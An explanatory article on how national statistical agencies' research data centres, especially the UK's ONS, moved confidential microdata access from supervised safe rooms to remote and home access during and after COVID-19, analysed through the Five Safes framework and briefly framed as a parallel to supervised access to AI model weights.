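# How statistical research data centres moved to remote access during the COVID-19 pandemic, and what it implies for supervised access to AI model weights

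## How researchers reached confidential data before March 2020

National statistical agencies collect records about people, households and firms from censuses, surveys and government registers, and publish totals and averages. Researchers want the underlying records, called microdata, because a published average cannot show, for example, whether the people who lost a benefit are the same people who then found work. Since the 1980s, a growing number of agencies have run research data centres, services through which approved researchers analyse microdata under the agency's rules. In many countries, researchers had to do this in a supervised room. When the COVID-19 pandemic closed those rooms in March 2020, agencies had to decide whether to let the same researchers analyse the same records from home. AI developers face a related choice when outsiders ask to study model weights, the learned numbers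 that make up an AI model.

### Why records without names stay confidential

Before a researcher sees any microdata, the agency strips out names, addresses and identity numbers. Often that is not enough, because postcode, age, sex and occupation together may fit only one person. *Five Safes*, a 2016 paper by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton on how to design access to research data, gives the extreme example of a 109-year-old man living in Brussels. Someone could find his name with a little searching, and would then also know whatever else his record holds, perhaps his income or his illnesses.

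Agencies can make records less detailed by replacing exact ages with age bands or dropping the postcode. A common standard, k-anonymity, requires at least k records to share every combination of identifying traits, so an intruder who finds a match has at most a one-in-k chance of having found the right person. This loss of detail is acceptable for most household surveys, and agencies release the resulting files under licence. Business records are harder to anonymise because people with access to them will immediately recognise the well-known companies, as Thygesen (2003) wrote for Statistics Denmark in *Challenges for traditional approaches to confidentiality protection*. Ritchie (2005), at the Office for National Statistics (ONS), wrote in *Access to business microdata in the UK* that nobody can anonymise company data effectively without destroying almost all the information in them.

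For the richest data, agencies kept the detail and controlled access. Besides providing access to data, staff at the research data centre serving Germany's Institute for Employment Research turn raw administrative records into documented datasets and carry out their own research, according to *Institute for Employment Research, Germany* (Müller and vom Berge, 2020). ONS opened its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in January 2004 for ten academic researchers, according to *Secure access to confidential microdata* (Ritchie, 2008). The present service had 868 active projects in July 2026, by ONS's own count.

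### Three ways of working

The oldest arrangement is the safe room. sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a handbook on protecting statistical data, describes the usual set-up. The researcher travels to the agency and uses a computer that staff have loaded with the project's data and some statistical software. Ideally the computer has no internet connection or email and does not accept memory sticks. The researcher can read individual records while a member of staff supervises, but cannot take anything away. Staff first check that the tables and regressions reveal nobody's information, a step known as output checking, and then send on whatever passes.

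In quite a few safe rooms, researchers already worked under supervision over a remote connection to data held elsewhere, sometimes in another country. *Technical and organisational measures for remote access to the micro data* (Heining and Bender, 2012) explains that from October 2011, users of the German employment data could visit guest rooms in four other German research data centres, at a university in Mannheim, and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The records stayed on a server in Nuremberg, and the machines in the guest rooms could do little except open a connection to it. The US Census Bureau's terminals hold no data either.

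Remote execution removes the need for a supervised room, because the researcher never sees the records. The agency supplies a full description of the variables, sometimes with a fake dataset of the same structure so that the researcher can find errors in the code before submitting it. Staff read the submitted code for commands that would print individual records, run it on the real data, check the results and send them back. This is slow for both researchers and staff. Analysts seldom settle on the right model at the first attempt, and the agency has to check every run because it cannot tell which ones will end up in the paper. The Luxembourg Income Study, which holds comparative data on household incomes, works this way. *A strategy for controlled and secure access to microdata at Statistics Netherlands* (ten Bosch and Hoeve, 2006) reported that researchers there had made little use of the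 option.

Remote desktop restores the researcher's view of the data. Statistics Sweden's *MONA user guide* (2026) explains that mouse clicks and key presses go to the agency's servers, which do all the processing and send back an image of the running programs. The researcher sees what a visitor to the safe room would see, including individual records, but receives no file. Results are normally checked before release, as they are in the safe room. Denmark's system instead emailed output to researchers every five minutes and logged each message. Staff examined the printouts afterwards and contacted anyone whose tables were too detailed.

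With a remote desktop, no one sits beside the researcher, so the agency relies on its record of what each account did. Desai and colleagues do not think much is lost, because in their experience hardly anyone regularly monitors the cameras in safe rooms, and electronic supervision and audit logs can be much more effective. This is their judgement as practitioners, and they offer no measurements to support it. Audit logs also cover only what happens on the server.

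The connection works the same way from a university office (office access) as from a private residence (home access), but agencies treated the two very differently. Ritchie noted in 2005 that researchers could in principle have reached the ONS laboratory from anywhere with an internet connection or a phone line, but ONS confined it to its own sites. He attributed this limit to the perception of acceptable risk, and added that outsiders find it easier to attack a perception than a technical constraint.

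### The Five Safes

ONS already had a simple model for arguing about acceptable risk, which it had devised in 2003 to explain the planned laboratory to its board. The model's four parts were safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. A fifth, safe data, was added in 2007. For years it was called the VML security model, after the laboratory's initials. According to Desai and colleagues, the name "Five Safes" came from an unknown person in New Zealand who searched Google for "felix ritchie Five Safes" in 2013.

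"Safe projects" concerns whether the use of the data is appropriate, lawful and of some benefit to the public. The 2005 version also included the aim of avoiding projects that would embarrass ONS.

"Safe people" concerns whether researchers will follow the rules, which depends on their training and on credible penalties. Before 2002, ONS hired researchers on £1 contracts. After a breach, it could have asked for the pound back or sought a criminal prosecution, but Ritchie thought neither threat was credible. The replacement contracts also bound the researcher's institution, so a university would have to discipline its own staff.

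Safe settings covers the place, the equipment and the supervision. Safe data covers how easily someone could identify a person or firm from the records themselves, and safe outputs covers how easily someone could do so from the results that are released. ONS required every cell of a table to be based on at least ten people or firms, though staff could tighten or waive the rule once they knew how the researcher had produced the table.

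Despite the name, each of the five is a matter of degree. Ritchie's short 2017 paper, *The ‘Five Safes’*, describes safety "as a scale, not a switch". The data owner (the body legally responsible for a dataset) rates each of the five separately and then asks whether the combination is good enough. A file that anyone may download comes with no control over who uses it, where, or for what, so the data themselves must be close to harmless. The planners of the ONS laboratory took the opposite approach. They assumed that the data were unsafe and put all their effort into the other four. The case for home access rests on the same reasoning, that an agency can accept a weaker setting if it tightens something else, for instance by admitting only researchers with a good record or by holding back the most sensitive files.

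The Five Safes framework cannot determine how much one control must be tightened to make up for loosening another. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that none of the five dimensions yields an absolute and objective measure, and that an agency's view of the risk will always be partly subjective. Two agencies could assess the same spare bedroom, apply the framework correctly and reach opposite decisions. Desai and colleagues also observe that the controls other than blurring the data tend to tighten together, with stricter vetting, premises and output checks for more detailed records. Giving up one control while keeping or tightening the rest was sound in theory, but most access arrangements had not developed that way.

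### What a room can prevent

The rules for the German guest rooms give a fairly complete list of what supervision adds. Local staff checked the visitor's passport or identity card against a list of approved users, unlocked the room and stayed while the visitor worked. If the terminal sat idle, the connection dropped, and it could be restored only with a second password that the staff held and the visitor did not know. Staff also made sure that nobody copied anything from the screen by hand, used a phone, camera or laptop, or talked to people outside the room.

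A remote desktop enforces none of this. In 2006, ten Bosch and Hoeve acknowledged that a researcher could photograph the screen or rebuild the data with text-recognition software. Their remedy was to state clearly in the regulations that this was forbidden. Their system took a fingerprint at login, which established who had opened the session but not who was looking at the screen an hour later. They wanted to repeat the check during long sessions, but their technical partner could not yet provide this. Ritchie had the same reservation about Denmark's remote desktop. He otherwise considered it cheap, flexible and very secure, but asked how the agency could know that only approved users were in front of the terminal.

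A supervisor in the room cannot stop a researcher from remembering a number, and one company's turnover is easy to remember. Ritchie called this an irreducible risk, one that no technical precaution can remove, and it was his main reason for putting so much weight on safe people. Supervisors also do not always understand what is on the screen. In the summer of 2005 ONS extended its laboratory to an office in Southport, which it chose as a test because nobody there knew the datasets. It told the local managers to remove a researcher at the first suspicion and ask questions afterwards.

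Many safeguards are the same whether researchers work remotely or in a supervised room. The server has the same defences, and staff apply the same output checks. Researchers sign the same kind of contract and have the same legal duty of confidentiality; in Denmark the criminal code applied to remote users from the start. A supervised room adds control over what researchers do in front of the screen, such as photographing it. Photographs take data out slowly, because each one captures a single screenful rather than a register of millions, but one screenful is enough to breach confidentiality if it includes the right firm.

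### Remote desktop before the pandemic

Statistics Denmark opened workstations on its own premises to researchers in 1986 and added a remote desktop in 2001. By March 2003 it had authorised 43 institutions, on terms that Thygesen sets out in full. Only permanent research groups with a head and several researchers could apply, because sanctions would have had little effect on anyone else. Researchers received only the data their project needed, and business records had to be at least a year old. They logged in with a token, a small device rented from the agency. Statistics Denmark could inspect without notice. A researcher who broke the terms would lose access for at least three years, possibly permanently, and the institution's authorisation would be temporarily suspended.

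Those terms ruled out home computers and any others that nobody could properly supervise. In December 2002 the agency's board decided that remote access from within the institution was as secure as a visit to the agency, and opened the same datasets to both. Use of the remote service rose sharply, and Thygesen expected the workstations at the agency to close before long.

Statistics Denmark later lifted its ban on access from home. Its 2014 paper, *The Danish system for access to micro data*, describes a standard authorisation that let an institution connect its researchers' home computers, with inspections and penalties unchanged. Foreign institutions could not apply because the agency saw no effective way to enforce a contract abroad, so a foreign researcher had to become affiliated with a Danish institution willing to take responsibility. Under the agency's current guidance, *Rules for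 working with microdata*, users may still work from either their workplace or home, and must keep the screen out of sight of uninvolved colleagues and their own families.

The Netherlands took longer to move from on-site to remote access. Scherpenzeel, in *Remote access to register data*, dates the on-site service to 1994 and the remote one to 2006. In December 2006, Statistics Netherlands announced the fourth institute to sign up, in the press release *CBS en WODC sluiten overeenkomst over datagebruik op eigen werkplek*. For the next decade, remote access meant working in something close to a small safe room on the researcher's own premises. Under Statistics Netherlands' *Requirements for Remote Access PC*, the institution had to provide a lockable room, which an employee of the agency inspected in person, and a desktop computer used for nothing else. Users carried a smart card that stored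 their fingerprints, and the screen had to be hidden from unauthorised people outside the room.

*More flexible access to CBS microdata for researchers* (van der Sangen, 2017) reports that some 700 researchers on 300 projects were using CBS's remote scheme by early 2017. At one government research institute, economists often had to compete for a place at the five approved machines. In January 2017 CBS began a trial that let about 60 researchers log in from any workplace with a token and a code sent by text message. The trial ended in April. Afterwards, according to Radboud University's guidance for staff, *Remote access CBS Microdata*, researchers no longer needed a lockable room and could work from home.

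In exchange, Statistics Netherlands imposed stricter requirements on researchers. They had to pass a test on privacy rules and then answer a privacy question before logging in, and anyone who broke the rules could lose privileges. The Five Safes allow stronger control of users to compensate for a weaker setting, and the agency made this trade-off three years before the pandemic. It also relaxed a second control by letting researchers who had applied the output guidelines correctly receive results under embargo before staff had checked them.

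Other countries also had some form of remote access. *White Paper on Remote Access to Sensitive Data in the Social Sciences* (Bishop, Broeder and colleagues, 2022) lists Sweden, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and France among those that offered it by 2013, France through a dedicated secure data centre, and adds Finland, Norway, Estonia, Ireland and several more by 2019. Survey archives such as ICPSR in Michigan and the UK Data Service ran similar services, and academics could use the UK Data Service's Secure Lab from their university desks. The list slightly overstates how far remote access had spread, because some of these systems worked from anywhere but others still required a university office or a safe room. Müller and vom Berge attribute Germany's lag behind Denmark and Finland to national data protection law.

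## United Kingdom: the Office for National Statistics allows work from home

By March 2020 researchers no longer had to work in ONS's own buildings. The laboratory ONS opened in 2004 had become the Secure Research Service, a remote desktop through which accredited researchers analyse records about people and firms. Many of these records belong to other government departments. Researchers could use the service in a safe room or, if their employer had signed an Assured Organisational Connectivity (AOC) agreement with ONS, from their desks at work. ONS said that spring that home access was "not usually permitted because of data security concerns".

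AOC existed largely to satisfy the data owners. Hutchinson, Corti and Thomas, who worked for the service at ONS, explain in *Getting AOC connected to the Office for National Statistics* that no department would release data to the service unless it trusted how ONS protects the data. An AOC agreement assures the department that a university or other employer has good enough security for its researchers to connect from the office. Only four organisations had one in March 2020, according to O'Donnell's *Remote access to secure data in the ONS Secure Research Service (SRS)*, although some others still connected under older agreements.

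### A temporary policy for urgent work

When the first lockdown began, ONS closed its safe rooms and sent its own staff home. Many employers also closed their offices, so an AOC agreement alone was little help, and researchers asked whether they could connect from home. ONS worked out a policy with its suppliers, security experts and senior managers, and consulted the Department for Education, the UK Data Service and Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK), the publicly funded partnership that was paying to expand the service. It decided that some projects could go ahead from home, in order of importance, and that the rest would have to wait.

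ONS had the policy ready within weeks. On 20 April 2020 an official described it to the Research Accreditation Panel, the independent body that approves researchers, projects and secure data services under the Digital Economy Act 2017. The panel welcomed the policy, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020). Setting up the home connections had already delayed a planned technical upgrade of the service.

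At first, ONS judged applications by their purpose and urgency. Applicants named the team members who needed access, explained why the work mattered to the government, and described how a delay would affect it. ONS promised a response within two working days. It treated the first approvals as a trial and said it might admit other important research once those connections had proved effective and secure. By the autumn, while the safe rooms were still shut, ONS was accepting applications from projects outside the high-priority group, according to ADR UK.

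South (2021), in *ONS Secure Research Service (SRS) update*, lists the five questions that ONS was by then using to test whether a project clearly needed home access:

- Is the project important to the UK's response to COVID-19, or to the current operation of the government and public services?
- Would a delay do significant harm to the public benefit of the research?
- Did a government department or local authority commission the project, or is one affiliated with it?
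- Does the project face a time limit that significantly affects its delivery?
- Is its funding at risk?

ONS used these questions to limit the number of home connections while it found out whether they worked. It said that setting priorities would help it show that its controls were robust. None of the questions concerns the sensitivity of the data or the chance of a leak. A study of COVID-19 deaths is no safer to run from home than a study of coastal tourism, a subject on which the panel approved a project that May. South gives no pass mark, and the last question meant that projects unrelated to the pandemic could still qualify if their grants were about to run out.

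A project that passed the test also needed the data owners' consent, which ONS could not give on their behalf. The Department for Education, for example, could refuse to allow home access to its pupil records, however urgent ONS thought the project was.

ONS made two other changes at the same time. It opened the service 24 hours a day, seven days a week; its safe rooms had kept office hours. It also moved researcher training online, because researchers must take the course and pass a test to be accredited. Staff wrote a shorter version of the classroom material, just as ONS was starting to rely more on researchers to behave well out of sight. They taught the first online course in April 2020, and by July 2021 they were training about 100 new researchers a month.

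### The conditions and the risks behind them

South also lists the conditions that applied to every approved project. He does not say which risk each condition addresses, but in most cases this is fairly clear from how a remote desktop works.

The researcher's institution had to have an AOC agreement, which ONS reviewed every year. Without one, a researcher might connect through a poorly protected network that ONS had not examined. The institution also had to promise that its staff would follow the legal and procedural rules, and to accept liability for any misuse. This liability makes up for the lack of supervision at home by giving the institution a reason to prevent misuse.

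In *Home and remote access*, a paper for the Economic and Social Research Council, Ritchie (2024) describes this as a deliberate trade-off between two of the Five Safes, settings and people. ONS accepted a higher theoretical risk in the setting, because a researcher might work somewhere unsuitable, and balanced it with extra commitments from employers, which strengthened its control over people. Ritchie adds that ONS had explained this reasoning informally several times but had not yet set it out in a risk review.

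Researchers had to use a computer supplied by their employer. A family computer may have several users and no one responsible for keeping it secure, and malicious software can record whatever appears on the screen. Researchers also had to connect through their employer's virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link that stops outsiders from seeing the contents of the screen as they travel over the internet. Many data services also use the VPN to reject computers whose network address they do not recognise.

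ONS required researchers to connect from within the UK. It did not explain this condition, though Statistics Denmark's difficulty with enforcing contracts abroad would apply here too. The condition can be hard to check. If a researcher's laptop connects directly to the data service, the service can estimate the laptop's location from its network address. But some universities route the connection through their own machine, and Ritchie points out that the service then receives only that machine's address, which does not show whether the researcher is in the UK.

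Finally, each researcher had to read and sign a user agreement, which their employer also signed off. A researcher who broke the rules could not claim not to know them, and ONS and the employer could cite the agreement if they imposed a penalty. ONS warned that anyone who connected from home without explicit approval could lose access, as could their whole organisation.

### What one university took on

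The University of Surrey's School of Economics wrote its own rules in October 2021. The current version, *Security and Usage Policy for SRS Secure Suites* (2024), covers both home access and two locked rooms on campus, which the school calls its secure suites. Liaison officers from the school's staff act as gatekeepers. A researcher with ONS's permission to work from home must notify them by email and sign a declaration that includes a warning of personal liability.

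At home, the researcher must use a university-maintained laptop and connect through the university's VPN. Breaking either rule carries a four-month ban, which the school can make permanent, although the ban as written is from the rooms on campus. Researchers may work only at home or in an office. In April 2024 the school amended the policy to rule out common areas, and the current text mentions staff restaurants, conference venues, trains and airport lounges.

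Anyone who suspects a security breach or data leak must report it within 24 hours to the liaison officers, the school secretary and the head of school. The penalty for not reporting is a six-month ban, which may become permanent. For the most serious cases, the school sets up a panel of four that includes representatives of the university's information security department and the faculty's human resources department. The panel must meet within 14 days of the discovery, hear the researcher's account, and decide whether to start disciplinary action.

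The policy defines a severe breach as one that might endanger the school's present or future access to the ONS service. ONS can cut off a whole organisation, so an economist who opens her project on a train puts her colleagues' research at risk as well as her own. The liability clause gave the university a reason to do some of the policing that ONS could not.

It is unclear how well the university could enforce its rules in researchers' homes. Eating or drinking in one of the secure suites brings a one-month ban, and a colleague there might well notice. The policy makes no provision for inspecting homes, and relies on the researcher's commitment to work safely and responsibly there. Some universities tried to reduce the risk with equipment. The *Assured Remote Access to the Office for National Statistics' Policy* (2021) of St George's, University of London requires an encrypted computer and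 a privacy screen, which makes the display hard to read from the side. It also makes the deputy principal for research responsible for the contract with ONS.

### How many researchers it reached

O'Donnell reports that the number of organisations with an AOC agreement rose from four in March 2020 to 81 in 2021. About 200 projects were then connecting remotely, many from home and the others from an office. South reports that the whole service had over 600 live projects and over 4,000 accredited researchers in July 2021. Remote connections therefore served about a third of projects, and home access served fewer. Neither O'Donnell nor South gives a separate figure for home access or explains what had happened to the other 400 or so projects.

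The rise from four to 81 probably overstates how many institutions were new to remote access. ONS required organisations with older remote agreements to convert them to AOC before their staff could work from home, so some of the 77 added organisations may already have had remote access from their offices. The count of 4,000 accredited researchers is also a poor measure of the number of users, because many people keep their accreditation between projects. In early 2023, when the total had reached about 6,000, only around 1,500 were working on a project at any given time, according to ONS's notice to users, *The future of the Secure Research Service*.

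Some researchers waited a long time for their institution to sign. Hutchinson and colleagues write that the process could be quick and painless if the organisation was committed, but that otherwise a researcher could spend months looking for the right people to provide signatures and assurances. Ritchie thought the early application form was needlessly complicated for universities, but he was surprised that AOC had not become almost universal by 2024, since it required fairly little of an institution. He attributed most of the delay to the universities.

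The number of agreements kept growing after the lockdowns. ONS (2022) announced that it had connected more than 100 organisations, and ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* gives a total of 156 for 2024–25, 20 more than the year before. London had 67, while Wales and Northern Ireland had four each. The service had about 800 live projects and 1,900 active researchers by then, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025).

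Output checking, however, became slower. In 2020 ONS apologised that it could take up to five working days. By November 2023 the average was closer to 15, which ONS attributed to high demand in its newsletter, *Service updates*. Researchers could now run an analysis from home but might wait three weeks to receive the resulting table.

### From temporary to permanent

The Research Accreditation Panel expected early on that the change would outlast the pandemic. The UK Statistics Authority's minutes for 29 May 2020 record the panel's agreement that home access for urgent work "sets a precedent for greater flexibility" once social distancing ended. In October the panel considered the first annual review of the Secure Research Service since its accreditation in 2019. The reviewers found that overall security had stayed at the same level and improved in some areas. The panel renewed the accreditation,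 but noted that some controls had slipped to a lower level of maturity and asked ONS to explain how it would improve them. The Authority's minutes do not identify those controls or connect them with home access.

ONS continued to call the arrangement temporary throughout 2021. In summer 2022, however, it wrote in a newsletter headed *Take part in User Research for the Integrated Data Service* that home access had run successfully for more than two years and would continue permanently wherever data owners agreed.

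ONS announced in the same newsletter that it would close its London safe room at the end of September, because it was moving to a shared government building that could not accommodate one. Its remaining safe rooms were in Newport, in south Wales, and Titchfield, in Hampshire. London researchers had to travel further or find a place elsewhere if their employer had no AOC agreement or the data owner refused home and office access. Ritchie reports complaints that the closure had drastically reduced their options.

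Ritchie also wrote in August 2024 that the ONS arrangement was still technically temporary. But he interviewed the data services in 2022, and ONS's own announcement is better evidence of its policy.

### The replacement that ONS abandoned

While ONS was making home access permanent, it was planning to close the Secure Research Service, which provided that access. In his July 2021 presentation, South said that a new Integrated Data Service would absorb it in the coming years. The new service would run on cloud computing, which could expand with demand, and would link data from across government. The Treasury set aside £178 million for it over the three years from 2022–23. In early 2023 ONS told researchers that it would start moving them to the new service that summer.

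ONS repeatedly delayed the move. In March 2024 it announced that the old service would take no new projects after 30 September (ADR UK, *ONS Secure Research Service announces dates for the transition*, 2024), and it planned to wind the service down until March 2026. In June it reviewed whether the new service could meet researchers' needs and dropped both dates. It told users that it still intended to complete the move eventually (*An important update about the transition from the SRS to the IDS*, 2024).

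By spring 2025 the programme had a "red" rating for delivery confidence. The National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, told a member of the House of Lords that this was primarily because of difficulty getting data owners' permission for analysis, in a letter included in Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025). Sir Robert Devereux, who reviewed ONS that June, heard from several people inside and outside the agency that the programme had at first been "high handed", in effect demanding data from other departments and playing down their worries about security. He also found, in a chapter the UK Statistics Authority published as *Programme Delivery*, that few government analysts outside ONS used the service and that its benefits were very low compared with its costs.

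ONS's *FOI reference* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, puts the programme's spending at about £223.7 million in the five financial years to 2024–25. This overstates the cost of the new service, because ONS had used substantial sums from the programme, with the Treasury's approval, for more general technology and data costs. The same reply reports that by July 2025 the service had 29 live projects and had hosted 205 users, of whom only 20 were researchers from outside government. The service it was supposed to replace had some 800 live projects.

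In July 2025 ONS announced that it would keep the Secure Research Service running indefinitely and that the Integrated Data Service would accept no new applications for external research. ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) adds that the Integrated Data Service's website had closed by 3 October. ONS shut down the whole programme that autumn, and later explained that it had put the resources into improving its core statistics (ONS, 2026).

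ONS had created AOC to give data owners confidence in remote access, and then asked each owner to agree before letting anyone work from home. Getting these agreements was slow and left many projects waiting. The Integrated Data Service had far more money and newer technology, but it could do little for researchers until the departments agreed to let them use the data.

### The rules in 2026

Data owners now set the access conditions for each dataset, and ONS expresses them as one of three levels. When it introduced the system in November 2023 there were four, but it has since dropped the strictest, which allowed only safe rooms. The levels in ONS's current rules are these:

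| Level | Safe room, SafePod or SafePoint | Office access through AOC | Home access through AOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A SafePod is a self-contained safe room, roughly a third the size of a shipping container, with a biometric lock and security cameras. Ritchie counted 21 at universities around the country in 2024. A SafePoint provides similar protection in converted office space, and the first is at the London School of Economics.

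A project takes the level of its lowest-level dataset. Suppose an economist's university has AOC approval for both office and home access. She is studying the effect of training on pay, using an earnings survey and a survey of employers, both at Level 3, so she can work at home. If she adds college records at Level 2, the whole project drops to Level 2, and she has to go to her university office even to look at the earnings survey. If she later adds tax records at Level 1, she has to book a safe room, a SafePod or a SafePoint for all her work on the project, whatever agreement her university has signed. She can still work at home on a separate project that uses only Level 3 data.

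The rule is blunt but has a practical reason. ONS puts all of a project's datasets in one workspace so that the researcher can match them, which means anyone who opens the project at home can also access its most sensitive records. One cautious data owner can therefore decide how a researcher uses everyone else's data. Without home access, researchers are much more limited in when they can work. Home access is available at any time, while ONS's safe rooms open from nine to four on weekdays. In 2024, SafePods were open for even fewer hours and could be fully booked for weeks.

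Where the economist can work also depends on her employer. If her university had approval only for office access, she could not work at home, even on a Level 3 project. If it had no AOC agreement, she would need a safe room, SafePod or SafePoint for every project.

The current rules leave out the five questions used during the pandemic, so a project no longer has to be urgent or useful to the government to qualify for home access. Researchers may still have to apply. The University of Dundee's *Secure access to data* (2025), a guide for its researchers, tells those who want to work from home to ask ONS for a form. ONS still lets the data owner choose whether to allow home access. Ritchie has proposed making it the default across the UK's accredited services and requiring data owners to provide evidence for anything stricter.

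Most of the 2020 conditions still apply, including the requirement to use the employer's computer and VPN. Researchers may not use a phone during a session except to receive a login code, and they may work only at the home address on their registration form. Ritchie objects to fixed addresses, which some other services also require, because an academic visiting another university cannot log in there, even over a secure academic network. He expects researchers to ignore restrictions that seem excessive. He would prefer a general rule that the place must be private and the connection secure, though he acknowledges there is no evidence on how well researchers follow either kind of rule. ONS still requires researchers to work at their registered address, and it forbids access from outside the UK "in all circumstances".

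## Scotland and the UK Data Service: amending permissions project by project

Two other British services were closer to offering home access than ONS. Researchers already connected from university computers to the UK Data Service's SecureLab and, for some projects, to Scotland's National Safe Haven. To let them connect from home, the services mostly needed the data owners' permission.

### Scotland closes its safe rooms

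Public Health Scotland is responsible for the health records in the National Safe Haven, and the Scottish Government for other records kept there. According to Research Data Scotland's guide *TREs and data access*, the University of Edinburgh runs the computers, and a Public Health Scotland team called eDRIS helps researchers with their applications.

The Scottish Government's *Charter for Safe Havens in Scotland* (2015), which covered research on NHS patient records, allowed researchers to connect remotely through a VPN only if the data owner agreed. Otherwise they had to use a terminal in a safe room.

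On 24 March 2020 the Scottish Government stopped accepting requests for tailor-made datasets unless they concerned COVID-19, because its analysts were busy with urgent work. Researchers who used the safe rooms had asked to continue from home. In a notice issued that day, *Covid-19* (2020), the government generally refused this but offered to consider temporary exceptions case by case. Officials would look at the type of data, the data owners' views, the public benefit of finishing the research within three months, and any pressure of time, money or staff. Any exception would end when the safe rooms returned to normal service.

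The first item on the list was the type of data, which ONS's questions did not cover. The notice does not specify which types would count against an application.

The rooms stayed shut for the rest of the year. On 9 December, ADR UK was still telling researchers that they could not access the data, and that staff were asking data owners whether they would allow temporary remote access. But by then at least two researchers were working from home.

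### Going back to the privacy panel

Research in the National Safe Haven commonly needs approval from a Public Benefit and Privacy Panel, which weighs a project's value against the risk to the people in the data. Scotland has two such panels, one for health and social care and one for statistics. A project that links census records goes to the statistics panel, and also to the health panel if it uses NHS data, according to National Records of Scotland's *Access to Census data for data linkage projects* (2018).

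A panel approved each project on specific terms. To work from home, researchers had to ask the panel that had approved their project to amend those terms, while eDRIS staff amended the data sharing agreements with the data owners. Some amendments came through very quickly, but others took longer, presumably because the panels had so many to deal with.

This description comes from two researchers, Ben Matthews and David Henderson, whose experiences appear in ADR UK's *Access to secure data during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2020). Matthews, a criminologist at the University of Edinburgh, often ran statistical models that took four hours or more. The safe room was several miles from where he usually worked, so he could not easily start a model and go to a meeting while it ran. At home he could fit the analysis around his other work.

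Henderson's projects did not require a safe room, but he had to use a computer at Edinburgh Napier University. He lived in the Highlands and travelled to Edinburgh once a fortnight. If he ran out of time to make a small correction to his results, it had to wait for the next trip.

Henderson thought his home was, in some ways, the safer place to work. To reach the data, he had to pass at least five security steps, a mix of passwords and two-factor checks at home, at the university and at the safe haven. He could also make sure that nobody else saw his screen, which he could never fully guarantee at the university. He acknowledged that not everyone's home would be so private. Matthews considered the technology highly secure and thought any remaining risk came from the user, but he was confident that his training had prepared him.

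Both men benefited from the change and wanted it to last. Their evidence on lost time is still convincing, because a fortnightly journey from the Highlands clearly takes a lot of time. Their evidence on security is much weaker. Henderson was comparing his home with a shared university office, where nobody had supervised him either, so we can learn little from his experience about giving up a safe room. The five login steps guard against strangers but not against an approved researcher who breaks the rules. Neither man could know how carefully other people were working at home.

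### A study that kept its room

The Scottish Longitudinal Study follows a sample of the population through linked census and other records. When its safe room closed, even its own staff could not reach the data from home, according to the study's *Update from the SLS-DSU*. They planned to give researchers synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the structure of the real ones. Researchers could develop their analysis on these at home, then visit briefly to run the final models on the real records.

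When the room reopened, social distancing limited it to two researchers at a time. Staff prioritised projects with imminent deadlines and could not yet prepare data for new projects, according to the Scottish Longitudinal Study's *SLS-DSU & Safe Setting is Open*.

National Records of Scotland's *Scottish Longitudinal Study Privacy Notice* (2025) now lets staff connect remotely, but the study's guidance still restricts researchers to a safe setting. The Scottish Longitudinal Study's *Methods for accessing SLS data* also lets established researchers submit code for staff to run, provided the models are simple enough to check.

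The Scottish Longitudinal Study's *SLS Safe-Setting User Agreement* (2026), which sets out the room's current rules, forbids phones, smart watches, books and researchers' own paper. Staff provide a notebook, which must stay in a cupboard in the room. Staff do not release intermediate results for researchers to show colleagues, but offer synthetic data instead.

### Home access in Scotland since the pandemic

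Ritchie found that eDRIS had kept home access, although the arrangement was still formally temporary. Of the data owners and services he covered, only the Scottish Government had said it intended to return to safe rooms. Whether or not it did, remote connection has been the most common way to reach the National Safe Haven's data since the start of the pandemic, according to Research Data Scotland's undated explainer *What are Trusted Research Environments?*

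The Scottish Government revised its charter in 2025. The 2015 clause on VPNs had allowed remote access "only with the agreement of the Data Controller(s)", the legal term for the data owners. The new charter, *Safe havens*, drops that condition from its VPN clause, but another clause still requires researchers to have the owner's permission. In an emergency such as a pandemic, the new charter also lets a safe haven depart from the usual rules if it gets specific additional permission from the data owners, which is roughly what eDRIS had to arrange in 2020.

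Home access is therefore now common in Scotland, but researchers are not entitled to it. Research Data Scotland tells applicants that they will get remote access "in some cases", depending on the project and the data, and the data's owner can still insist on a safe room.

Some projects no longer have to go to a privacy panel. Research Data Scotland's *Pioneering simpler access to Scotland's public data* describes a newer scheme in which suitable projects go through a triage based on the Five Safes. According to ADR UK's *Our data services*, a 24th pod, at the University of St Andrews, completed the SafePod network of secure rooms, and the pods can connect to Scottish Government and National Records of Scotland data.

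### The UK Data Service goes through the office computer

The UK Data Service opened SecureLab in 2011 for its most sensitive data. In March 2020 the service persuaded data owners to let its staff process data at home. A week later it extended home access to researchers, where the owners agreed and the researchers could meet extra conditions, according to the UK Data Service's *COVID-19*.

Researchers working from home remotely operated the approved office computer they had used before the pandemic, through a method their university approved, such as its VPN. They then opened SecureLab from the office computer. Because the connection still came from a machine that SecureLab's staff had already checked, the service had little to change on its own side, although there were now two computers to keep secure.

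The UK Data Service's conditions (2021) dealt with both. Researchers had to install security updates and antivirus software on the home and office computers, and keep screenshots as proof. While connected, they had to close every other window and stay off the rest of the internet. Nobody else in the household was allowed to see the screen. Researchers also needed their institution's approval, and had to have taken a course in information security in the past 12 months, other than the training that qualified them for SecureLab. They had to promise to stop working from home as soon as the COVID-19 service ended.

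The UK Data Service relied heavily on researchers' word. Under its guide for users of data from owners other than ONS, *UKDS SecureLab* (2023), researchers could connect from home as soon as they had agreed to the conditions in an online form, without waiting for confirmation.

The service published a list of those datasets whose owners allowed home access. An owner could decide once for a whole dataset, whereas in Scotland each project had to go back to its panel. Ritchie reports that researchers complained that seeking owners' approval one project at a time was time-consuming and made planning hard.

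ONS data required a separate application with its own criteria. A researcher who wanted to combine ONS data with another owner's had to apply for the ONS data first. The project could move to the researcher's home only if every owner agreed, which was also the rule at ONS.

The service also changed its rules for Special Licence data. These files are less detailed than those in SecureLab, and the service considers them effectively anonymised, but researchers store them on their institution's equipment. Home access therefore posed a different problem, because a researcher could take home a copy of the file. The temporary rules avoided this by having researchers connect remotely to the office computer where the file was already stored.

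The University of Westminster's *Working with Special Licence and Secure Lab data at home* (2020) lists twelve extra conditions for Special Licence data and nine for SecureLab. The university told its researchers that most were simple to meet, and that they might need help only with getting VPN access and completing the security course.

### Two years without a safe room

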